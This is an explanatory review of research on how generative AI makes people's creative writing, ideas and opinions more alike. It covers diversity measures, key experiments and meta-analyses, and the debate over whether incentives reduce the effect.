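# How generative AI narrows the range of what people produce: evidence from creative writing, crowd work and opinion

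## What homogenization means and how it is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code on request. Many people now use the same few systems for the same kinds of task, such as writing a short story, an advertisement or a school essay, or answering a survey. Experiments have repeatedly found that people who use these systems produce work that is more alike than work produced without AI, often even when judges rate the individual pieces as better. Researchers call this homogenization, which means a fall in the variety of different people's outputs, whatever happens to the quality of each one.

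Some researchers regard homogenization as a general effect of AI help. Others find that its size depends on how people use the system, and some argue that part of the measured sameness comes from weak measurement. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what studies compared and which formulas they used.

### One original piece, many similar ones

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, attribute much of the argument over AI and culture to people confusing novelty with diversity. Novelty, or originality, is the distance between a single work and a reference set, such as everything published earlier. Diversity is the degree to which the members of a set differ from one another. It is called collective diversity when the members come from different people.

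The originality of individual stories and the diversity of the whole set can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten writers working alone choose ten different plots, all familiar from earlier books. Then a chatbot offers eight of the writers the same unfamiliar plot, and they use it. Those eight stories are now more original compared with earlier books, but the ten stories together are less diverse.

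Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories and let some of them request story ideas from GPT-4, then a leading model. A separate group of 600 readers rated the stories. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas were rated 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, whether the story could become a publishable book) than stories by writers without AI. They were also more similar to one another, which a writer can't easily notice without comparing the stories. Youngblood and colleagues cite a brainstorming study in which each participant's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, but the combined pool of ideas was less varied.

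### How a language model produces text

Most of the research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model learns from a very large body of text. It then writes by choosing a likely next piece (a word or part of a word), adding it to the text so far, and choosing again. At each step the model gives every possible piece a score *z*, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

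*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *t*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *t*)

The program usually draws the next piece at random according to these probabilities, so the same request can lead to different answers. The temperature, *t*, sets how random the draw is. If three candidate words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top-scoring word has a 67% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1, a 51% chance at 2 and an 87% chance at 0.5. Near zero, the program almost always picks the top-scoring word.

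There is little good evidence that raising a model's temperature fixes the sameness of its output. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, had Llama 2, now an old model, write stories at temperatures from almost 0 up to 2. Novelty rose only weakly with temperature, and incoherence rose more clearly. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), which counts quality as part of novelty, higher temperatures raised novelty up to a point, after which the text deteriorated and novelty fell. One likely reason is that randomness at each word changes the phrasing sooner than the subject. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, concluded that settings of this kind mostly affect form rather than meaning.

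A model that has only learned to predict text is a base model. It can continue a story from its first line, but it is an unreliable assistant because it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore give it further training, called post-training, first on sample answers and then with feedback, often people's choices between two answers. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot uses a post-trained model. Post-trained models give less varied answers than the base models they come from, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found for the openly published Olmo 3 models.

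### Three comparisons

Studies of homogenization make three different comparisons, and writers often cite one in support of another. For example, *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) treats Doshi and Hauser's experiment and a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev as showing the same pattern. But Moon and colleagues compared essays people wrote without AI to essays GPT-4 wrote, and found that the human essays added roughly two to eight times as much to the collective diversity of meaning.

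**Model output against human output.** The researcher collects many texts from a model and many from people on the same task. Large samples are easy to collect, so this is a good way to learn how varied the model's output is. It cannot show what people do with that output. They may reject it, rewrite it or ask for something else, and Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, found that writers' final texts differed from one another much more than the AI's first drafts did. Repeating one prompt hundreds of times may also understate the variety that users get, since they word their requests differently. For these reasons, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) separates the variety of a model's output from the variety of what people produce with it, and studies the population of people working with AI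 instead of the model's output alone.

Some studies randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare what the two groups produce, so any difference between the groups can be attributed to access to the tool. This comparison bears most directly on homogenization. Researchers can also use it to measure adoption, the share of a person's final text that came from the AI's suggestions. But each result applies to one task, one tool and one set of instructions, usually within a single short session, and participants tend to work in isolation. Youngblood and colleagues object that pooling independent pieces describes individual work, not how a population's work changes as people read and rework what others have made. In one experiment they describe, where stories passed from one participant to the next, mixed networks of humans and AI became more diverse over successive rounds than networks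 of AI alone.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that falls between these two comparisons. It has 1,375 student essays, 1,375 essays written by a model, and three more sets in which the model revised the student essays under different instructions. Comparing these sets can show whether the revised essays end up close to the model's own essays, halfway between the students' and the model's, or somewhere new. Because no student chose the instructions or rejected a change, the study shows what a model does to human text but not how a person would have responded to the revisions.

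**Comparing writing from before and after AI became common** is the only one of these methods that covers what people write outside experiments. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) combined this kind of observation with experiments and linked the spread of AI writing assistants to a decline in linguistic diversity. A later analysis by Sourati's group covers more than 880,000 texts and finds that writing styles have grown more similar, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But other things also change over time, including who is writing, about what, and on which websites. In the board game Go, for example, four centuries of game records discussed by Youngblood and colleagues show that the variety of professionals' opening moves peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before the arrival of the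 superhuman programs that players now study with. The decline coincided with many small groups of players merging into a few large ones. A before-and-after comparison could wrongly attribute all of it to the programs. Adding an experiment helps because it can at least show that AI is capable of producing the change.

### The measures

Most recent studies start from an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a text. A separate model produces these lists, in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The usual comparison of two embeddings **a** and **b** is their cosine similarity:

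cos(**a**, **b**) = Σₖ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ / (√Σₖ *a*ₖ² × √Σₖ *b*ₖ²)

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. For a set of *n* texts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the mean pairwise similarity is the average over all of them:

mean similarity = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ sim(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), summing over all pairs *i* < *j*

A higher value means a less diverse set. Any measure of similarity between two texts can replace the cosine. Doshi and Hauser instead compared each story with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group, which gives higher numbers. In a large set, with embeddings scaled to length 1, the result is close to the square root of the mean pairwise similarity, so a set with a mean pairwise similarity of 0.64 scores about 0.80 by their method. Figures from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking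 which formula each study used.

Other measures work on the words themselves. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and *n*-gram diversity compares the number of different runs with the number of all runs, after joining the texts into one:

*n*-gram diversity = Σₙ₌₁⁴ (number of different *n*-grams / number of all *n*-grams)

"The dog saw the cat" has five words, four of them distinct, so its ratio for single words is 0.8. Repeating the sentence halves that ratio to 0.4. The ratios for the four lengths can add up to at most 4.

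The compression ratio rests on the fact that a program such as gzip, which shrinks computer files, saves more space when the text repeats itself:

compression ratio = size of the original text / size of the compressed text

A higher ratio of original size to compressed size means more repetition. Some authors invert this ratio, so that a higher number means less repetition. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) divides the compressed size by the original and gets 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text, which means the machine text was less repetitive. The result also depends on whether the texts are compressed separately or together. Compressing each text separately detects repetition within it, but detecting what different authors share requires compressing all the texts together.

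The effective number of ideas starts from a count. Someone sorts the outputs by idea and works out the share *p*ᵢ of each. Then

effective number = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread. Taking the exponential converts it to the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety as the uneven mix observed.

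### Ten stories

Ten stories with ten different plots have an effective number of 10. If eight of the stories share one plot and the other two each have their own, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.639, and the effective number is exp(0.639), or about 1.9. By this measure, the set with three plots is about as varied as one with two equally common plots. Of the 45 pairs of stories, 28 share a plot.

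The table adds two more cases. Its last column is based on the assumption that two stories have an embedding similarity of 0.9 if they share a plot and 0.7 if they don't. The second figure is close to what Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, between answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same prompt.

| How ten stories divide among plots | Effective number | Share of the commonest plot | Pairs with the same plot | Mean pairwise similarity |
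|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different plots | 10 | 10% | 0 of 45 | 0.70 |
| Five and five | 2 | 50% | 20 of 45 | 0.79 |
| Eight, one and one | 1.9 | 80% | 28 of 45 | 0.82 |
| One plot for all | 1 | 100% | 45 of 45 | 0.90 |

The effective number is almost the same for the two middle rows, although one set has two rival plots and the other has a single dominant plot with a couple of exceptions. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read it together with the share of the most common idea. Mean similarity is even less informative about how the plots in a set are distributed, since ten mild variations on a single theme could also average 0.82. It also rises by only 0.12 between the first row and the third, although nearly all the variety of plot disappears. A small change in cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The stories in Doshi and Hauser's study became more similar by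 less than one point on a scale of 100. They note that the human-only stories spanned only about eight points, so the increase was roughly a tenth of the range.

The Vendi Score is another measure, and it removes the need to sort stories by hand. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) explains that it applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the table of all pairwise similarities. (Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how the variation in such a table spreads over independent directions.) If stories with the same plot have similarity 1 and all others 0, the score for the eight-one-one set is again 1.9. But with a more realistic similarity of 0.7 between different plots, ten stories with ten plots get a Vendi Score of only about 3.2, while sorting by hand gives 10, although both methods are meant to give an effective number.

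### Why the measures disagree

Word-level measures respond to phrasing and meaning-level measures respond mainly to content, and a writer can vary one without the other. Zhang and colleagues compare two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. The situation changes in the first set, where one sentence has the couple leaving the dog behind, while the second set mostly rearranges one statement. The second set scores higher for diversity on a measure of word overlap (0.593 against 0.486) because its word order keeps changing, but the first set scores higher on the Vendi Score computed on embeddings (2.69 against 1.92).

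Real models show the same split on a larger scale. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from the base version of Olmo 3 with stories from a post-trained version. Their index of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A study using only the first measure would have reported a large gain in diversity, even though the post-trained model produced much the same stories in more varied language. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that 18 recent models express similar content in different words.

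Word-level results also conflict. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that almost all studies find a narrower vocabulary in AI text than in human text, but two find the reverse. Differences in length explain some of the conflict, because longer texts repeat more. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), news articles by human journalists averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, while GPT-4's summaries of such articles averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36. A higher ratio indicates more repetition, so the journalists' articles appear more repetitive. But when the researchers cut all the summaries in the study to equal length, the human summaries were more diverse than the models' summaries.

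It is difficult to choose a formula for similarity by checking which one agrees best with human judgment. Tevet and Berant found that people rate a set of texts as less diverse when its quality is low, and that they do not separate form from content well even when asked to. Still, their raters recognised differences in content far better than any formula did. Qiu and colleagues compared current tools with the judgments of eight people who rated 90 pairs of chatbot answers. Embedding similarity, the most widely used measure, is supposed to capture meaning, but it correlated only moderately with ratings of similarity in meaning (0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Matching the answers sentence by sentence did better, at 0.61. Embedding similarity had no reliable correlation with ratings of similarity in form.

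Researchers have no agreed standard for measuring variety, partly because no measure has proved good enough and partly because there are several kinds of variety. Someone choosing among product pitches cares about variety in ideas, while a linguist tracing an author's background cares about variety in phrasing. In the essays Inoshita and colleagues studied, AI revision removed 70–78% of the variation in how the parts of each text connected but increased the variation in the number of perspectives the texts considered, and no single score could show both changes. Some researchers, such as Jo and Raghavan, therefore choose a set of measures in advance. They must still choose a null, the level of similarity to expect if the claimed effect were absent, and researchers disagree about that choice too.

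## The view that AI help makes people's creative work more alike

Researchers who see homogenization as a general effect argue that many people take a task to the same system, it gives them similar material, and some of it ends up in their work. This can happen without anyone copying an answer outright. These researchers do not argue that AI makes people worse at creative work.

The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which people did the same task with and without AI, and from two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies. The three best-known experiments came out in 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Their exact figures are out of date, but the larger meta-analysis covers studies published up to early 2026 and also suggests that AI help makes people's work more alike.

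### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser recruited their 293 writers in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and did not select them for writing skill. The stories were for teenagers and young adults, and each was about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to topics and to one of three groups. One group of 95 had no AI, a second of 100 could click a button to get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third of 98 could ask for up to five.

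The button always sent GPT-4 the same instruction, which asked for a three-sentence summary of a story on the writer's topic. Writers couldn't change the instruction or copy and paste the resulting idea, so they had to retype or rework whatever they took from it. Nearly nine in ten writers who had the option asked for at least one idea.

The 600 evaluators each read six stories and rated them from 1 to 9, at first without knowing that some writers had access to AI. The novelty score averages ratings of how novel, original and rare a story seemed. The usefulness score averages ratings of how well it suited its audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to take it on. The table shows how the two AI groups differed from the writers without AI.

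| Change compared with writers without AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the other stories in the group (scale of 0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |
| Similarity to an AI idea on the same topic | +5.2% | +5.0% |

Stories written with up to five ideas from AI scored about a third of a rating point higher for novelty and nearly half a point higher for usefulness. Evaluators also found these stories better written and more enjoyable, but no funnier. The writers' ratings of their own stories showed no reliable difference between the groups.

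Almost all the benefit went to the less creative writers. Before writing, everyone took a short test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible and were scored by the distances between the words' embeddings. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7%, usefulness by 11.5%, and ratings of how well written the stories were by up to 26.6%. High scorers wrote well-rated stories in every group, and AI ideas made little difference to their ratings. The low scorers caught up with the high scorers, but Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI made the best stories better than those the most creative people wrote alone.

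The rise in similarity is better compared with the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average, than with the range of the human-only stories. The rise is a tenth of that range, but the range depends entirely on the two most extreme stories. Working back from the p-value that Doshi and Hauser report for the five-idea group gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The 0.72-point rise is therefore roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is modest but not negligible.

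The last row of the table suggests where the similarity came from. For writers who had asked for an idea, Doshi and Hauser compared the story with the first idea the writer saw. For everyone else, they used a random AI idea on the same topic. Stories by writers with AI access were closer to the idea, so these writers had evidently taken something from it. But the design may have exaggerated the overlap. All the AI ideas for jungle stories came from the same instruction, whereas ordinary users can word their own requests and keep asking.

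### Similar suggestions to different people

In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) removed that restriction by letting participants type whatever they liked into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Of the 36 people they recruited, 31 pasted in the wording of the task unchanged. Most then added context or asked for more, but those who tried unusual prompts produced ideas no more distinctive by the study's measures. Because the study gave people a ready-made question to paste, which they often don't have in everyday life, it does not show how varied people's requests normally are.

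Anderson and colleagues compared ChatGPT with another creativity aid rather than with no help. The other aid was Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with prompts such as "Turn it upside down". The researchers analysed data from 33 participants, after excluding three people who did not follow instructions. Each participant used both tools and had eight minutes for each of four tasks. Two tasks asked for ways to improve a toy or a jigsaw puzzle, and the other two asked what would happen if fog hid everything but people's feet, or if gravity became very weak. The participants produced 1,271 ideas.

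The researchers measured how far each idea lay from the average embedding of all ideas for the same task. The mean distance was 0.28 with the cards and 0.24 with ChatGPT, so the ChatGPT ideas were closer together. They also measured how far each person's ideas lay from that person's own average and found no detectable difference between the tools. With ChatGPT, people listed about 15% more ideas, and their lists covered about 27% more categories.

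Anderson and colleagues conclude that the overlap arose because ChatGPT gave similar ideas to different people. If it had instead caused fixation, the design researchers' term for being unable to get away from an example one has seen, each person's own list would have narrowed, and it did not. Participants can notice and reduce repetition in their own lists, but they can't detect overlap with lists they can't see.

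The cards did not have the same effect, even though the deck is small and different people can draw the same card. Anderson and colleagues think this is because people have to do more work to get from a card to an idea. Each person has to interpret "Turn it upside down" to get an idea for a toy, and people interpret it differently, whereas ChatGPT's suggestions already look like finished answers. In line with this, participants credited themselves with 64% of the responsibility for their ideas when they used the cards and 48% when they used ChatGPT. Only one participant pasted in a whole ChatGPT answer without editing it.

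The result is not strong by itself. The sample is small, the p-value (0.038) is not far below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers found no reliable difference in how many ideas were unique to one participant. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from ChatGPT narrowing people's ideas and how much from the cards widening them.

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) recorded every keystroke, so they could trace the shared material directly. They hired 38 freelance writers in the United States to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten questions, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model) and one with InstructGPT (a version post-trained on human feedback). Pressing the tab key brought up five possible continuations,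 which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Each condition yielded 100 essays, ten for each question.

The writers used the two models in much the same way. They asked for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted them about 70% of the time, and the model's text made up about a third of the finished essay. Padmakumar and He had another model reduce each essay to its key points, then measured how much the wording of those points overlapped between essays on the same question. The average similarity was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 for those written with the base model and 0.166 for those written with the post-trained model. Only the post-trained model's figure was reliably higher than the others. The share of key points that were distinct was 94%, 93% and 88% for the same three groups at one of the settings the researchers tried, and the order was the same at the other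 settings.

Each similarity score comes from comparing an essay with the nine others on its question, so the scores are not independent of one another, although the main significance test assumes they are. A second test, which avoids this problem by reshuffling the essays between the groups 1,000 times, confirmed that the InstructGPT essays contained fewer distinct key points.

The keystroke records show that the extra similarity was in the text that came from InstructGPT. The phrases that writers typed themselves repeated no more often when they had a model's help, and the key points they contributed were about as similar with one model as with the other. The five continuations that InstructGPT offered at any one moment were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.20, against 0.11 for the base model.

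Padmakumar and He did not detect a reliable rise in similarity among essays written with the base model, GPT-3, although all the writers shared it and it supplied as much of their text as the post-trained model did. The essays were slightly more similar than those written alone, so a study of this size may have missed a small effect. Still, the result is a problem for the simplest version of the view, that work becomes more alike whenever many people share one source. A shared source seems to matter mainly when it keeps offering the same things. This qualification changes little in practice, because nearly everyone uses post-trained models.

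Newer work confirms that models' own ideas are less varied than people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five sets of ideas, including business proposals and unusual uses for everyday objects. The average similarity was 0.09 higher among AI-generated ideas than among human ones (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). The AI-generated ideas in this comparison came from models alone, not from people using them.

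### How large the effect is

Meta-analyses combine studies that used different scales by converting each result into standard deviations. Cohen's *d* is the usual form:

*d* = (mean similarity with AI − mean similarity without AI) / standard deviation of the scores

Hedges' *g* is the same quantity with a small reduction, because *d* tends to come out slightly too high in small samples:

*g* ≈ *d* × (1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9)), where *N* is the total number of participants

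With 40 participants the correction is only 2%, so the two can be read on the same scale. Anderson and colleagues found a difference of 0.04, which is a *d* of 0.47 because the distances in their study had a standard deviation of about 0.075.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a *g* of −0.86 for diversity. The value is negative because the paper measures a fall in diversity, while others measure a rise in similarity. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) reports a small but statistically significant effect. The conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), which covers the same number of studies and effect sizes, puts the effect at *d* = 0.334.

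The last row of the table below converts these figures into the chance that a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece is more like the rest of its group than a randomly chosen human-only piece is like the rest of its own. If AI help had no effect, the chance would be 50%. The calculation assumes that the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

| | Holzner and colleagues | de Rooij and Biskjaer |
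|---|---|---|
| Search covers work up to | May 2025 | early 2026 |
| Studies of diversity | 4 | 19 |
| Effect sizes | 6 | 61 |
| Size of the effect | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Chance that the AI-assisted piece is the more typical one | 73% | 59% |

Holzner and colleagues' higher figure rests on very little evidence. They reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants, but only four of these, with 1,017 participants, measured diversity. Two of the six effects come from Doshi and Hauser, whose one-idea and five-idea groups were compared with the same 95 human-only writers, so they are not fully independent. Another comes from a study of short stories by 59 people and 60 language models. Its title and its entry in Holzner and colleagues' list suggest that it compared human stories with stories the models wrote themselves. If so, it does not measure how AI help affects people's writing.

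A single extreme result also inflates the average effect. Without it, Holzner and colleagues get −0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.91 to −0.40. The studies still disagree strongly. The researchers estimate that about 94% of the variation among the six results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they estimate, a similar new study could have a true effect anywhere from about −2 to slightly above zero.

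How Holzner and colleagues chose studies also matters. They searched for titles containing words such as "creative" or "idea", and accepted only experiments that put different people in the AI and human-only groups. Their list doesn't include the experiments by Padmakumar and He or Anderson and colleagues, in which the same people worked under every condition. The effect in Anderson and colleagues' study was about half as large as Holzner and colleagues' average.

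Some of the remaining gap between the meta-analyses may come from how their studies scored similarity. Some studies give each text its average similarity to all the others, while others treat every pair of texts as a separate score. Averaging evens out the extremes, so the averaged scores have a smaller standard deviation, and dividing the same shift by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger *d*.

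De Rooij and Biskjaer's figure is the better estimate of the average effect. They used a three-level model, which accounts for the tendency of results from the same study to be similar, so a study that reports many results does not count as many independent studies. They found that publication bias, the tendency for striking results to get published more easily, did not explain the effect. An effect of 0.33 is small by the usual conventions. The evidence that the effect is above zero is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

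### Tasks, later work and real-world settings

De Rooij and Biskjaer also asked where the effect is strongest. They sorted the experiments into divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. Divergent thinking tasks, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip, are very open. Idea generation tasks pose a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport.

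The effect was strongest in idea generation, and the other three types did not clearly differ from one another. One likely reason is that a definite problem has fewer sensible solutions, so a chatbot's first suggestions are usable without changes and people accept them. There may also be a statistical reason. If people's unaided answers to a narrow problem are already more alike, their standard deviation is smaller, so the same shift towards the average gives a larger *d*.

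Holzner and colleagues had too few results to compare types of task. They found that diversity fell more among academic participants (*g* = −1.26) than among the general public, but with only six effects, the difference could easily reflect which tasks the academics happened to do.

In some of the experiments in de Rooij and Biskjaer's review, people did a new creative task after they had stopped using AI, and their work still seemed more alike. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They also examined studies of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and found a small but significant fall in diversity. Both results rest on few studies, and the second compares different periods, between which things other than AI may have changed.

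Most of the studies concern text, and music is poorly represented. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), in most of this research a person is in charge of the task and AI contributes suggestions, ideas or continuations. But current systems can do much of a writing task themselves, with a person stepping in at some stage. We can infer little from the pooled effect about the variety of work that people produce this way.

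### From creative work to ways of thinking

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion paper in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) extend the argument well beyond stories and product ideas. They argue that language models are making people more alike in their writing style, perspectives and reasoning. The paper draws on other people's studies and some of their own.

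They argue that the training data over-represent some languages and outlooks, and that training then favours patterns that are common and easy to generalise, so rarer ones fade further. As a result, in their view, the models converge on the norms of Western, educated and well-off English speakers, and users may mistake these norms for a neutral standard of good writing or clear thinking. People absorb the models' phrasing and framing and write more text like it, and developers then train later models on that text.

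Books, schools and search engines also spread common ideas, but Sourati and colleagues argue that people had to absorb what these taught and apply it themselves, often much later, adapting it as they did. A language model, by contrast, can deliver the finished argument. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett quotes Sourati as saying that the effect can also reach people who never use a chatbot, because they may feel pressure to speak and think like those around them who do.

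The harm they fear most is to groups. Research on the wisdom of crowds has found that the average of many people's guesses is often close to the truth, because their errors point in different directions and cancel out. The relation is exact:

(error of the average guess)² = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses

Suppose the right answer is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 130. They are wrong by 20 on average, but their errors cancel out, so the average of their guesses is exactly right. Then suppose an AI adviser leads them to guess 108, 110, 110 and 112 instead. Nobody is further from the truth than before, and the average individual error has halved to 10. But all four guesses are too high, so the average guess is now wrong by 10 as well. Sourati and colleagues point to experiments in which language models, asked to stand in for a crowd, gave uniform answers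 without the variation that averaging relies on.

They accept that diversity has costs. People who differ greatly find it harder to coordinate and to understand one another. A shared standard language can protect speakers of less prestigious dialects from prejudice, and writing that reveals less about its author offers some privacy. But what writing reveals can also be useful. Early signs of Alzheimer's disease, for example, include missing function words and repetition, which an AI writing assistant might remove before anyone noticed them.

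The evidence Sourati and colleagues cite is uneven across the three respects. For style, they have a direct finding from their own group: when language models polished people's posts, articles and essays, the texts became more alike in complexity and the author's traits became harder to predict. For reasoning, most of the evidence concerns the models. In one study they describe, GPT-4o took four times as long to learn a classification rule with exceptions when it was prompted to reason step by step. This may be a good reason to distrust a single style of reasoning, but it doesn't show that people who use the model come to reason in that style. For effects on people, they rely partly on experiments by Doshi and Hauser and by Anderson and colleagues, which measured ideas and stories after at most an hour or so. Sourati and colleagues say that long-term studies of reasoning and memory are missing.

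### Whether better individual work makes up for the loss

One objection is that most people would accept slightly more similar stories in exchange for better ones. Holzner and colleagues did find that the work people produced with AI was more creative than the work people produced without it (*g* = 0.27). Subtracting the loss of diversity from this gain would be a mistake, because although both are in standard deviations, the gain is in the quality of single pieces and the loss is in the variety across a set.

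Whether better but more similar work is a good trade depends on what the work is for. Someone who needs one decent bedtime story gains from a better story and loses nothing if a stranger has a similar one. A company that collects 200 proposals to find one exceptional idea may lose out if the proposals are alike. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, researchers who analysed four of their own studies tell managers that the typical AI-assisted output is more creative but that the set as a whole varies less. Doshi and Hauser's results give such a company further reason for caution, since AI improved the weaker stories but not the best ones.

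De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that their result points to a shift in where creative diversity occurs and where AI use may constrain it. Their paper calls this a reorganization, and they do not regard it as a loss of creativity. The experiment by Anderson and colleagues fits this description quite well. With ChatGPT, each person's list covered more categories, but the ideas of the group as a whole were more alike. The pooled figure in the meta-analysis, however, measures a fall in the differences between people and can't show whether diversity has risen elsewhere to make up for it, so "reorganization" claims more than that figure supports.

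The two researchers also argue that an effect too subtle to notice in one case can matter when very large numbers of people use similar systems. Wider use increases the share of all stories that AI has helped to write, and with it the chance that a reader keeps meeting the same plots. It does not make the average effect larger, though, so if a thousand AI-assisted stories are 0.33 of a standard deviation more alike, a million would be too.

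AI ideas may well benefit each writer less once most writers have the same help. Doshi and Hauser's evaluators read only six stories each, two on each topic, so they had little chance to notice that an idea was common. A reader who had seen the same twist in dozens of other stories might not have rated it as novel. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a reason to use AI, but stories become less varied as more writers use it.

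## The view that the effect depends on incentives and on who supplies the ideas

Some researchers accept that people's work became more alike in the early experiments but attribute this to the experiments' design. Participants had little to gain from being original, and the AI gave them ready-made ideas or finished their sentences. If that is the cause, people could avoid homogenization by using the same systems differently.

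Supporters of this view expect people who gain from standing out to rework the AI's text or discard it. They also expect a group's work to stay varied as long as people think of the ideas themselves and AI only helps carry them out. De Rooij and Biskjaer's finding that the effect is strongest in idea generation fits the second expectation. But tasks differ in many other ways too, so experiments that change the incentive or the AI's role within one task are a better test.

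### Paying for originality

Jo and Raghavan varied the incentive in two experiments. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories of 250–350 words, and in the second, 400 people wrote pitches of 100–125 words for a digital camera. In both, they randomly assigned writers to four equal groups. Half the writers had a chat assistant running on GPT-5 mini, and half had no AI. Within each half, the researchers promised some writers a bonus for originality and the others a bonus for quality.

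Story writers in the originality groups read that they were competing against thousands of entries and should try to stand out. Only the most original work would earn a bonus. Those in the quality groups imagined an assignment for an introductory writing class, and everyone who met the standard would earn a bonus. Writers with AI had to send the assistant at least one message, but they could ask for anything and ignore the answers.

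Most of them asked for at least one full draft (91% in the story experiment and 83% in the pitch experiment). The first drafts were very alike, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up. On the embedding measures, these drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, so their revisions restored much of the variety.

They did not restore all of it. Jo and Raghavan ran 28 tests comparing AI-assisted with human-only texts, using seven embedding measures in each of two experiments under each of two incentives. The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike in 19 of the tests, distributed as follows.

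| Measures on which AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike | Bonus for quality | Bonus for originality |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Product pitches | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The counts suggest that the originality bonus helped, but comparing the two groups of AI users directly is a better test. Pitches written for originality were significantly more diverse on six of the seven measures. Stories written for originality were also more diverse on most measures, but none of the differences was significant. The bonus may matter less for stories, or the story experiment, which had half as many people, may have been too small to detect its effect.

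Jo and Raghavan also estimated how much of AI's effect the originality bonus cancelled:

share cancelled = 1 − (AI's effect with the originality bonus / AI's effect with the quality bonus)

AI's effect here is the mean pairwise similarity of the AI-assisted texts minus that of the human-only texts. On one widely used embedding model, the effect among pitches was 0.117 with the quality bonus and 0.030 with the originality bonus, a reduction of about 74%. The reduction was between 66% and 79% on the four general-purpose embedding models, but only 8% and 28% on two models built to capture style. Writers without AI also varied their style more when they could earn an originality bonus, so the gap in style between them and the AI users hardly closed. All these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 74% reduction runs from 39% to 109%, and for the stories every interval includes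 zero.

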